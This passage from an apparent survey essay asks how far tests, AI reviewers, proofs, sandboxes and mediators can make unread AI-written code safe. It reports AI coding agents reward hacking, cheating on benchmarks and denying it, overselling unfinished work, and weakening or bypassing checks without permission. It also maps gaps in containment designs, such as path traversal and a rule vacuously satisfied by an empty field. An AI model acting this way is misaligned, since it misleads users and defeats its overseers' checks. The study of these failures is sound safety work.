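One of their examples, from a separate test on correct programs, shows why copying the code is tempting. The task describes a shape that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by adding every neighbouring cell. The program counts the cells with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it used the same formula as the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the task, it described the growth step by step, and the verifier could not prove that the two descriptions agree. The second specification was more useful because it described the task independently of the program, whereas the first would have been just as easy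 to prove if the formula had been wrong.

Rewarding an AI for passing verification worsens the mismatch between specifications and what people meant. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a system that trains models to write specifications and gives no reward for trivial ones such as "ensures true", a postcondition that every program satisfies. Without that rule, an empty specification that verifies could receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a model learned to write short, repetitive programs that satisfied weak specifications without solving the tasks. *Specula* (2026) reports that agents may weaken invariants just to make a model of a system match its recorded behaviour.

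*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) stresses that an AI can exploit a gap in a specification without intending to deceive. If the requirements reward a storage system for speed but don't require it to keep its clients' data, a search for the fastest program may find one that never stores anything. An adversarial AI could create such a gap on purpose. In Farchi's banking study, ChatGPT left out the rule that customers may pay only from their own accounts, apparently by oversight. An AI planning a theft could leave out the same rule and write code that exploits the omission, and the proof would still be valid.

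One defence is to have someone else write the specification from the original request, before any code exists, and not let the AI that writes the code change it. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on correct programs, specifications written without seeing the code passed verification 9% of the time, compared with 18% for those written from both the code and the task. Part of what was missing was supporting detail for the proof, such as loop invariants, which the AI that writes the code could add later without changing the postcondition.

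Wang and colleagues also tried a partial separation, in which the model first worked out the expected conditions from the task alone and then wrote the specification after seeing the code. On the faulty programs, this produced 680 faithful specifications instead of 676. We can't infer much from this result about a strict separation, because the model could still adapt its specification to the code in the second step.

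If the second author is a separate session of the same model, it is less likely to copy from the code, but the two sessions may still share misreadings. A different model makes shared misreadings less likely. If the two models' specifications disagree, a tool can look for an input on which they allow different results and ask the user which result is right.

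## What can tests and AI reviewers establish?

Most software has no full formal specification, only requests, examples and rules that cover part of what people want. To decide whether to run it, teams test the program and, increasingly, ask another AI to review the code. Neither method proves the program correct, but both can catch faults in behaviour that nobody has described formally.

### Four kinds of test

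Suppose an AI writes a program that splits a restaurant bill among a group of people, in whole cents.

An ordinary test might check that splitting a bill of 10.00 four ways gives 2.50 each. Passing it shows that the program gets this one bill right, and someone had to work out the answer in advance.

A *property-based test* checks a rule that every answer must obey, using inputs generated by a computer. For the bill, the shares must add up to the total, and no two may differ by more than a cent. If the program splits 10.00 three ways as 3.33 each, the test fails because a cent is missing. A computer can test a million random bills this way without anyone working out the answers. But the rule doesn't cover who pays the extra cent, so a program that always charges it to the same person would pass.

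A fuzzer also generates inputs, including malformed ones, and checks for general signs of failure such as a crash. It might find that the program crashes when the group has zero people. It needs almost no information about what the program is for, so it won't detect if the shares are wrong.

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. This works well when a trusted older version exists or when several programs do the same job, as with the compilers that Csmith tested. Agreement is harder to interpret because both programs may contain the same mistake.

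How much a run of passes establishes depends on the number of tests and how testers chose them. As with a random sample of programs, *n* passes on inputs drawn at random from actual use give about 95% confidence in a failure rate below 3 in *n*. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, collected 27 student-written programs for the same simplified anti-missile system. They accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests, which suggests a failure rate below 1.5%. They then ran every program on a million more tests. The worst failed 9,656, just under 1%, and a program that bad has about a one-in-seven chance of passing 200 tests. A serious-looking error in another program, using the wrong variable for one coordinate, caused only 1,297 failures in the million tests.

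In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers.

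These calculations also assume that the AI's bugs are accidental. An adversarial AI could write code that misbehaves only on an input that random testing would never draw.

### Squeezing a program between checks

Regehr's plan is to remove an AI's opportunities for failure. Taken to its limit, which Regehr calls an aspiration, the plan would put an executable check on every aspect of the program that matters and leave the model "zero degrees of freedom".

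The C compiler that Claude wrote shows that bugs can remain when tests leave some of a program's behavior unchecked. It passed a "torture test" suite of more than 900 programs that developers use to validate production compilers. Regehr reports that it still had 34 miscompilation bugs, which make a compiler translate a correct program into one that does something else. Csmith, one of the two tools that Regehr thinks would have prevented these bugs, generates its own tests and so serves as a vast test suite.

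*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in the same compiler. The compiler passed 97.8% of the paper's basic tests but only 83.3% of a larger set, and nearly all the extra failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected. One such program passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The torture suite never checks for this. Csmith generates only valid programs, so adding it would have removed the miscompilation bugs but not this weakness.

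Regehr's most successful example uses two opposing checks. Compilers try to work out facts about a program's values before it runs. One such analysis tracks which binary digits of a number are certain. For example, two even numbers both end in 0 in binary, so their sum does too. For each operation, someone has to write a rule that works out what is known about the result from what is known about the inputs. The rule is *sound* if it never marks a digit as certain when it could be different, and *precise* if it marks as many digits as certain as it can.

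Either check is easy to satisfy alone. A rule can be sound by always answering "unknown", which is useless, or precise by claiming to know every digit, which makes it unsound. A rule that does well on both checks is probably a good one. Without the checks, OpenAI's Codex wrote rules that Regehr describes as not bad but not great. With tools that measured soundness and precision, it wrote better rules than Regehr had seen in any real compiler or from the group's own earlier system. The rules were sometimes long because nothing limited their length, but a cap on code size would be easy to add as a third check.

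Few programs have such a neat pair of measures, but the idea applies to other programs too. For example, the storage system mentioned earlier, which was fast because it never stored anything, would immediately fail a second check that tried to read the data back.

Some aspects of software have no good check. Regehr lists architecture, needless complexity, the polish of a user interface and much of security, such as the misuse of an encryption library. An AI built JustHTML, a program that reads web pages, largely by working through an existing test suite, but the program's structure was so poor that its human author had to guide the AI through a reorganisation. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, similarly found that automatic scoring overestimated what an agent had achieved. METR's graders also looked for missing documentation, inadequate tests and code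 that was hard to read or maintain, any of which could stop a project from accepting a change.

Regehr concludes that code from current agents is generally unsuitable where security or maintainability is important. This may be too pessimistic about security, since the proofs about Signal's library show that some security properties can be checked once someone has stated them. The conclusion still seems right for maintainability.

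### What happens to a check when the AI aims at it

Suppose a test suite lets a wrong program through 1% of the time. If an AI writes one program and it passes, that is good evidence that the program works. But if the AI doesn't understand the problem and keeps revising until something passes, there is a 95% chance that at least one wrong version will get through within 300 attempts. A pass is then weak evidence, because the process would probably have ended in a pass whether or not the AI had solved the problem.

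Revising code after a failed check works better than guessing blindly, because the error message often leads to a proper repair. But a generator that games the check is also better than blind guessing at finding the 1% that the check misses.

Hidden tests avoid this problem as long as the AI never sees them and nobody uses their results to choose between versions. SpecBench uses them to measure how far visible tests mislead. It has 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The AI gets a description of the program and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. In a database, for example, one visible test might join two tables and another might group some results, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The description requires the combinations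 too, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues then calculate

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were still often large. They averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Code running a model from early 2026.

The worst gaps were on the larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points below 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100, meaning a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, but the trend is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on tests because a program is too long to read.

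Most of the gap looks more like ordinary failure than like gaming the tests, though Zhao and colleagues call it "reward hacking", a common name for such gaming. They found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. More often, the agent had built each feature separately, without the shared parts that would let the features work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest programmer of limited ability might produce the same result, since the hidden tests are harder. The gap is therefore a good measure of how much a test score overestimates a program, but not of how often an AI cheats.

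Software that chooses between versions of a program can make the result worse even when the AI has done honest work. In one run, the AI wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run then replaced it with a version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in the same paper, the effect grew as the AI kept optimising. Agents tried to speed up routines for graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of the routine alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of a complete workload that used it. The success rate on the visible score was 26 points higher than on the hidden one after 10 rounds of revision, and 58 points higher after 100.

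Showing the AI more tests sometimes helps. When SpecBench's visible tests included combinations of features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Once a team sends failures on hidden tests back to the AI for repair, those tests are no longer hidden, so the team needs new ones. Property-based tests and fuzzers can generate new inputs on every run, so the AI has no fixed list to fit.

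### Cheating and overstated success

Some agents cheat knowingly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models gamed its tasks while showing awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found cheating in some apparently successful runs on tasks that would take a person many hours. It also found that agents "routinely" acted deceptively or went beyond what the user had allowed in order to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's fuller risk report, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test in which agents recreate complex programs.

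Cheating distorts the scores that people use to judge coding models. OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor had an AI audit 731 attempts by one model on the same benchmark, and the AI auditor classified 63% of the successes as not the model's own work.

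In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments that clearly called for honest work but included an opportunity to cheat. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On software tasks alone, they ranged from 0% for three of the agents to 68%. One of those three, GPT-6 Sol, had an overall rate of 72%, so good conduct on one kind of task is a poor guide to conduct on others. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

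Telling an AI not to cheat does not reliably stop it. In a 2025 test by METR that Rogero reproduces, adding "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer intended. Phan and colleagues found that reminders can reduce cheating substantially, but one model cheated more with a reminder than without.

Results are mixed on whether newer models cheat less. In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps. In CheatBench, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models on matched tasks, even when they had found the opportunity. One explanation is that models cheat less on tasks they can do honestly. Cheating rates on a fixed set of tasks would then tend to fall as models improve, and rise again on harder tasks. Rogero describes a benchmark where some models that behaved well on the standard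 tasks resumed cheating on harder versions. People give better models bigger jobs, so a falling rate on last year's benchmark is only mildly reassuring. If SpecBench's trend holds, a new model's worst gaps would have to shrink by 27 points to stay level on programs ten times as long.

Coding agents appear to behave much better in ordinary use than in these tests, which researchers design to be tempting. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and the rest from its own staff's work. An AI judge looked for "overselling", where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the record supports. The judge marked overselling as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, and a second AI then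 argued against each of those severe verdicts.

Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own. Because the users, tasks and models all varied, the reason for the difference is unclear and the results can't be used to rank the models. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions about a product. The tool for asking them was broken and returned blank answers, and the agent filed a list of decisions the user had never made.

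A team that runs 500 sessions a week would see about nine severe cases a week at the higher rate and one every two weeks at the lower. A simple partial remedy is to have the software that runs the tests send the results directly to the person deciding, so that it doesn't matter whether the agent describes them accurately. This works only if the agent can't weaken the checks. Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening or bypassing checks without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions.

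### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a code change and comments on it, much as a colleague would. It can notice problems that no test covers, such as a missing feature, and can read far more code than people can.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes early AI reviewers that OpenAI trained to read a question and ChatGPT's answer and write a critique, attaching each comment to a quotation from the answer. To get examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then ranked critiques of it. They also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it included nitpicks or bugs that did not exist. These qualities can conflict. For example, a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one that makes two minor, correct points.

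Current AI reviewers catch many faults, but estimates vary widely. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on 1,800 review tasks containing bugs that people had confirmed. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, caught in its top five comments 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured much lower rates on 584 changes that each contained a known defect. The strongest systems found about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial reviewer found 8.1%.

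The tests differ in their models, scoring and choice of bugs, so it isn't clear which figure a team should expect. Pereira and colleagues built their test from problems reported after the faulty change was already in the code, which makes the 64.2% the fairer comparison. AI reviewers seem to do worse on the bugs that people also missed, which is where a second reviewer would help most. They also struggle when the evidence is spread out. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed many defects that became apparent only over several rounds of discussion and revision.

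False alarms matter as much as missed bugs. Suppose one change in 200 has a serious fault, and a reviewer catches 64% of faulty changes but also objects to 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 changes, it flags 32 of the 50 faulty ones and about 500 good ones. Someone who investigates every flag will find a real fault only 6% of the time, and may well stop looking carefully. If the reviewer caught the same number of bugs but had a false-alarm rate of 1%, 24% of its flags would be real faults.

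Good figures for false alarms are harder to find. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) had three sizes of Claude model review both correct patches and plausible but wrong ones. Most of the false alarms were about behaviour that the project's official fix shares. The reviewer may have misunderstood what the project wanted, or the official fix may have an unnoticed flaw, and only someone who knows the project could tell which. Model size also affected what the reviewers looked for. The two larger models raised missing functionality nine and ten times, while the smallest raised it once and more often asked for additional tests.

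If a coding agent revises its work until an AI reviewer approves it, some revisions will fix faults and others will only make them harder for that reviewer to detect. The reviewer's catch rate on ordinary code will then overstate its catch rate on code revised this way. A team could estimate the difference by having a separate reviewer, whose feedback the agent never sees, examine a sample of the approved changes.

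### Debate and checkable answers

*Debate* is one of two proposals for helping a weak judge supervise a stronger AI. Two AIs argue opposite sides, and a person or a smaller model decides which is right. For example, one AI might argue that a program is correct and the other that it has a fault. The judge doesn't have to read the whole program, because the second AI has to point to a specific problem, and the two AIs narrow their dispute until the judge can settle it.

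This works better for code than for most subjects. An AI that thinks it has found a fault can supply an input that triggers it, and the judge can run the program to check. A claim that there is no fault is much harder to settle. The opposing AI's failure to find one is good evidence only if it was capable of finding one and tried. A test can't settle whether a design is maintainable, so the judge would have to rely on the arguments.

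*Prover–verifier training* changes how the AI writes. A larger model, the prover, produces solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. Training rewards the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, so the prover should learn to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. For software, that might mean shorter functions and explicit invariants. The risk is that the prover instead learns what persuades the verifier. To counter this, the prover also practises writing convincing wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from.

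Training of this kind needs a reliable way to tell which solutions are correct. That is easy for a sum with a known answer, but judging a large program again depends on tests and specifications that may be incomplete. Both proposals also depend on the AIs having different blind spots, and copies of one model may have the same ones.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before AI could write code. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. If half of each program's failures come from a mistake they share, both fail on about one in 2,000, or 500 times as often.

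Knight and Leveson wanted to know which of these was closer to the truth. Their 27 programs came from students at two universities, who had instructions not to discuss the project. From each program's failure rate, they calculated how often two or more should fail on the same test by chance. With failure rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that no program fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

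Subtracting P₀ and the chance of exactly one failure from 1 gives the chance of a joint failure, or about 126 joint failures in a million tests. The actual tests produced 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students forgot the case where the middle point is the corner of the angle they were measuring. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people tended to get the same parts wrong. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

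In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They kept the original specification and used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
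| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI-written programs were more reliable on average, but they failed together nearly four times as often as expected by chance. Even among pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs, and many of these pairs came from different coding agents.

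Most of the shared failures came from one geometric test, which decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous even when a small one would contain them.

Ron and colleagues still recommend N-version programming. They tried every group of three programs and took the majority answer, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Most of this improvement seems to come from outvoting one very bad program, which caused 56% of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been 173. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes, but when two of the three programs had the geometry mistake, they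 outvoted the one that was right.

The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 36% of faults. If their misses are independent, about 5% of faults will get past all three. If half of each reviewer's misses are faults that none of them can see, about 19% will get past all three, and adding more reviewers can't bring that below 18%. Using models from different companies may help, but models from several companies made the geometry mistake. A team can measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many get past every reviewer.

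Two different kinds of check probably share fewer mistakes than two different models do. A model that confuses the two circles when writing the program may confuse them again when reviewing it. A property-based test could instead draw a circle of the given size, put three random points inside it, and require the program to answer that they fit. Writing this test doesn't require knowing how to find the smallest circle, and the test would probably expose the mistake within a few tries.

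## Can unread code be confined by what it is allowed to do?

If a program that splits restaurant bills can only display numbers, a mistake in it does little harm. If it can also charge the diners' cards, the same mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, could empty their accounts. So people can make unread code safer by limiting what it can do, even if they don't find out whether it is correct.

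Confining unread code resembles the old proposal to keep an AI in a box, except that the box holds the AI's programs. Computer scientists worked out many of the principles in the 1970s, when organisations wanted many people to run their own programs on a shared computer.

### Only the powers the job requires

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One is *least privilege*, which means every program should run with only the powers its job requires. In the ledger example, the code that prints statements would be allowed to read balances but not change them.

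Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access unless a rule permits it, because people notice when a missing permission stops a program from working. If the rules list prohibitions instead, an omission gives a program access it shouldn't have, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

Systems can record permissions in two ways. An access control list is attached to a file or other object and lists who may use it. A program holds a *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. Most ordinary computers check who is running a program, so a program can usually open any file its user can. With capabilities, it can open only the files it holds tickets for, which suits unread code much better.

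*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability system built at Amazon for programs that AI agents write for themselves. An agent that keeps repeating a chore, such as counting the "to do" notes in a set of files, can write a program for it and then use that program as a tool. Any operation that touches a file, the network or another process requires a token. The program's type, which the compiler checks, lists the kinds of token the program requires, so people can see what it could do without reading the rest of the code. The program can use only tokens that the agent already holds. A machine-checked theorem shows that a helper agent starts with no more authority than the agent that created it.

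The design assumes that an attacker has already taken control of the AI, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. If the hijacked agent tries to send files to the attacker's server, the attempt fails because that server isn't among those its network token allows it to contact. Some of the protection is unproved. Preventing forged tokens relies on a tool that inspects every build rather than on a proof, and nothing proves that a malicious program can't affect the computer while L3M is loading it.

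### A guard that checks every request

Permissions are useful only if something enforces them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers and write their own programs. Any of those programs might be hostile. Teams testing existing systems had tried to break into them, and every known attempt had succeeded.

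The report proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it, with no exceptions.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson illustrated the requirements with a Honeywell computer that failed them. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that protection switched off, so the hardware did not check every access. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

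The size requirement matters even more when an AI writes the rest of the software, because the guarded code can grow from a thousand lines to a million while the guard stays the same size. A person could read the seL4 kernel, which enforces this kind of separation, in about 22 hours at the rate assumed earlier. The kernel has also been formally verified.

A *mediator* applies the same idea to effects. It is a small, fixed program that every effect of untrusted code must pass through, and it can refuse any of them.

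### Closing the other exits

A mediator is useless if the program can reach the disk or the network without going through it. A *sandbox* blocks those routes by running the program in an environment it cannot leave.

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a classic method that gives an untrusted module its own region of memory and rewrites its machine code so that it cannot write or jump outside that region. The rewritten module runs slightly slower, but the rest of the program can communicate with it much faster than if the hardware kept the two apart. *Native Client* describes a sandbox that used this technique to run untrusted programs in a web browser, where a secure runtime managed their interaction with the rest of the system. Neither design depends on who wrote the code or what they intended.

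A sandbox with no openings would make almost any program harmless, but also nearly useless. An invoice program, for example, has to pay suppliers. If the sandbox lets it contact the bank, the sandbox usually can't distinguish a correct payment from a theft, so something has to check what goes through the opening.

### Containment verification

AI agents usually act through a framework, ordinary software that receives the AI's chosen action and carries it out. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that one such framework enforces certain limits whatever the AI does.

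The proof models the AI as a procedure with no body. The verifier, Dafny, is given only the procedure's return type, called Action, so the proof must hold for every value of that type. It therefore covers a helpful, confused or hostile AI, because each can return only an Action value.

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a transition system, which has five parts:

- a set of states *S*, such as the files read so far
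- a set of actions *A* that the AI may return
- a set of boundary events *E*, which are what the framework then does to the outside world, including nothing
- a starting state
- a rule for which event *e* and next state *s′* can follow when the AI returns action *a* in state *s*.

A safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. For example, it might require that every file the framework reads be in the agent's own folder. Suppose that folder is /work and the agent may use only a search tool.

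| Action the AI returns | Boundary event |
|---|---|
| Read /work/notes.txt | The framework reads the file |
| Read /etc/passwd | Nothing |
| Call the search tool | The framework runs the search |
| Call the email tool | Nothing |

The AI can return any of these actions in any order. The policy restricts only the events.

The proof uses two versions of the framework, a simple model *M* and a detailed version *I*, and connects them by refinement, as Klein and colleagues did for seL4. It has to establish three conditions:

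1. The two versions start in corresponding states.
2. Whenever they are in corresponding states and the detailed version responds to an action with some event, the model can respond to the same action with a corresponding event, and the two end up in corresponding states again.
3. If the model's step satisfies the model's policy, the matching step of the detailed version satisfies its own policy:

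Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s′_M) ⇒ Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s′_I)

The theorem also assumes that the model satisfies its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions. Dafny checks this too. The detailed version therefore satisfies its policy at every step, no matter what chooses the actions.

The argument is an induction over the actions an AI chooses, and it assumes nothing about the AI's ability or motives. The first condition ensures that the two versions match at the start, and the second ensures that they still match after each action. So the model has a run with exactly the same actions. That run is safe because all of the model's runs are safe, and the third condition implies that each step of the detailed version is safe too.

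### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. Their version accepts four kinds of action and enforces three limits. The agent may read only files under its own folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

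PocketFlow is 100 lines long and a person could read it in 15 minutes, so its length alone hardly justifies a proof. But the proof covers every possible sequence of actions, which a reader would find hard to do. Moon and Varshney regard widely used frameworks, which have many more kinds of action, as the real engineering test.

The three limits are also weaker than they may sound. In the theorem, the first limit requires each path the agent reads to start with the path of its folder. The path /work/../etc/passwd starts with /work but leads outside it, because ".." means "go up one folder". The policy would permit this path unless other code simplified paths first. (L3M has a separate theorem against paths that leave the folder this way.) The second limit checks only a tool's name. If email were on the approved list, this policy would let the agent send anything to anyone, although a stricter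 policy could also restrict the recipient.

AI models wrote the specification and the proof. The step that derived the safety property had no access to the code, so that the specification would not merely describe it. Three automatic gates then checked that the result compiled, that a gutted version of the proof failed, and that a version with a plausible error failed.

The gates can miss a rule that restricts nothing. Moon and Varshney repeated the process on an agent that looks up documents, this time letting the AI see the code. Their template had a field for tool calls, but this agent recorded its documents in a different field. The AI left the tool-call field empty, so the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was true only because there were never any calls to check. The proof passed every gate, even though nothing checked which documents the agent read. When the AI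 could not see the code, it used the tool-call field to stand for documents, and the rule did restrict them. Moon and Varshney recommend an extra check that each rule applies to something that can happen.

The trusted base includes the policy, Dafny and its compiler, a small piece of code that passes the AI's actions to the framework, and the definitions that link the model's states and events to real ones, but not the AI.

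The guarantee also assumes *effect exclusivity*, which means that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the modelled interface. The theorem does not cover a direct call to the operating system, because that would bypass the interface. If the permitted actions include one as general as "run this command", the guarantee is only as strong as whatever limits the command.

Effect exclusivity is harder to arrange for unread programs than for a language model. A model only produces text, and the framework controls what happens to it, whereas a program runs on the computer and can try to open files directly. The theorem could cover such a program too, since it doesn't matter what chooses the actions, but only if a sandbox ensures that the program can act only by returning an action to the framework.

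### Code that proposes and a mediator that commits

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a stricter check for code that an AI rewrites often. Its example is a device driver, the software that turns an operating system's requests into commands for hardware such as a disk. An AI could regenerate the driver for each computer and workload to make it faster. But a wrong command can destroy data permanently, and the paper assumes that the AI might be hostile.

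In their design, the driver has no access to the disk. It only plans, and a handwritten mediator performs every effect:

1. The mediator passes a request from the operating system's kernel to the driver.
2. The driver looks up the information that the specification lets it see, such as which slots in the disk's queue are free. It receives a token, which it cannot forge, for that request and that information.
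3. The driver proposes one command and returns the token.
4. The mediator checks that the token is still valid, then compares the command with the original request.
5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command and reads the result from the disk. Otherwise nothing reaches the disk.

Each token works once, so the driver can't turn one request into two writes. If the information has changed since the driver looked it up, for instance because another command has taken the slot, the mediator rejects the proposal and the driver has to plan again.

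Suppose the kernel asks to write eight blocks from memory buffer B, starting at block 100, and the driver proposes to start at block 200.

| Field | Kernel's request | Driver's proposal | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Write | Write | Must match | Pass |
| First block | 100 | 200 | Must match | Fail |
| Number of blocks | 8 | 8 | Must match | Pass |
| Source of the data | B | B | Must match | Pass |
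| Queue slot | Not specified | Any free slot | Must be free | Pass |

The mediator rejects the command because 100 is not 200. The command would have overwritten blocks 200 to 207, and no later version of the driver could have restored them.

Other safeguards would probably miss this error. Hardware that restricts which memory a device can use would allow the access because B is an approved buffer. A monitor that enforces the disk's general safety rules would allow it because the block number is legal. Tests would catch the error only if they happened to trigger it. The mediator catches it because it has access to the kernel's request.

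The mediator also doesn't rely on the driver to report the result of a write. The specification lists three possible results (success, an error and a partial write), and the mediator reads the actual one from the disk. A driver therefore cannot report a failed write as a success.

Hu and colleagues call this a position paper. They have not implemented the design, formally proved anything about it or measured its speed. Speed could be a problem because the mediator checks and sends commands one at a time, and they acknowledge that the check may be too slow for drivers.

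### When a mediator can judge an effect

The design works only if the mediator can determine what an effect means. Hu and colleagues give six conditions, half of which depend on the kind of effect being mediated. A disk command meets those three conditions, but a file system's block writes do not.

| Condition | Disk command from a driver | Block write from a file system |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility: one effect reveals which operation it belongs to | The command itself shows whether it is a write or a read | The same write could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder, or could be corruption |
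| Observable inputs: the mediator sees everything the rule depends on | It sees the request and the approved buffer | It doesn't see who made the request, so it can't check their permission |
| Correlatability: the mediator can group effects by operation and put them in order | Each command is one complete operation | Writes from simultaneous operations mix together without labels |

The remaining conditions depend on how engineers build the system. *Completeness* means that every change visible outside the program passes through the mediator. Shared memory can break this condition, because a driver that can write to memory the rest of the system uses can make changes without proposing them. *Outcome enumerability* means that the possible results of an effect can be completely listed. If the disk returned a result not on the list, the mediator could not determine the disk's state and should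 stop.

*Explicit durability* concerns crashes. After a successful write, the data has reached the disk, but a power cut might still erase it. The driver therefore has to propose a separate command to make the data permanent, so the mediator can confirm that this has happened.

For a file system, the solution is to mediate at a higher level. An operation such as "create this folder" comes with the folder's name and the user's identity, and the mediator can check both. But the mediator must then track every file name and a fingerprint of every file's contents, which makes it much larger. If it worked from block writes instead, it would have to reconstruct the operations behind them by re-implementing much of the file system, and it would then be too large to meet Anderson's third requirement.

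The same reasoning applies to business software. A mediator can check a request such as "pay supplier 17 the sum of 500", but it can check little in the encrypted network packets that carry the payment.

A driver is also an unusually favourable case because the kernel specifies each write in advance. Most business software has no such specification. An invoice program itself determines whom to pay and how much, so the mediator has no request to compare a payment with. The mediator can still enforce general rules, such as an approved list of suppliers, but these would not catch a payment to the wrong supplier on the list.

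### Prove the program or check its effects?

Hu and colleagues argue that a mediator suits frequently rewritten code better than proof does. A proof applies to one version of a program. If the AI rewrites the driver every night, each version needs a new proof, and someone has to make sure the proof covers the code that runs. The mediator and its specification stay the same, so a new driver needs no new evidence and is allowed to do no more than the old one.

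They also point out that a proof relies on a model of the hardware, and no such model is complete. If the model is wrong, the program may cause irreversible damage without warning, whereas a mediator examines the actual command. They add that a hostile AI need not supply a proof. That objection is weak because, under proof-carrying code, the user's computer refuses to run a program that arrives without one.

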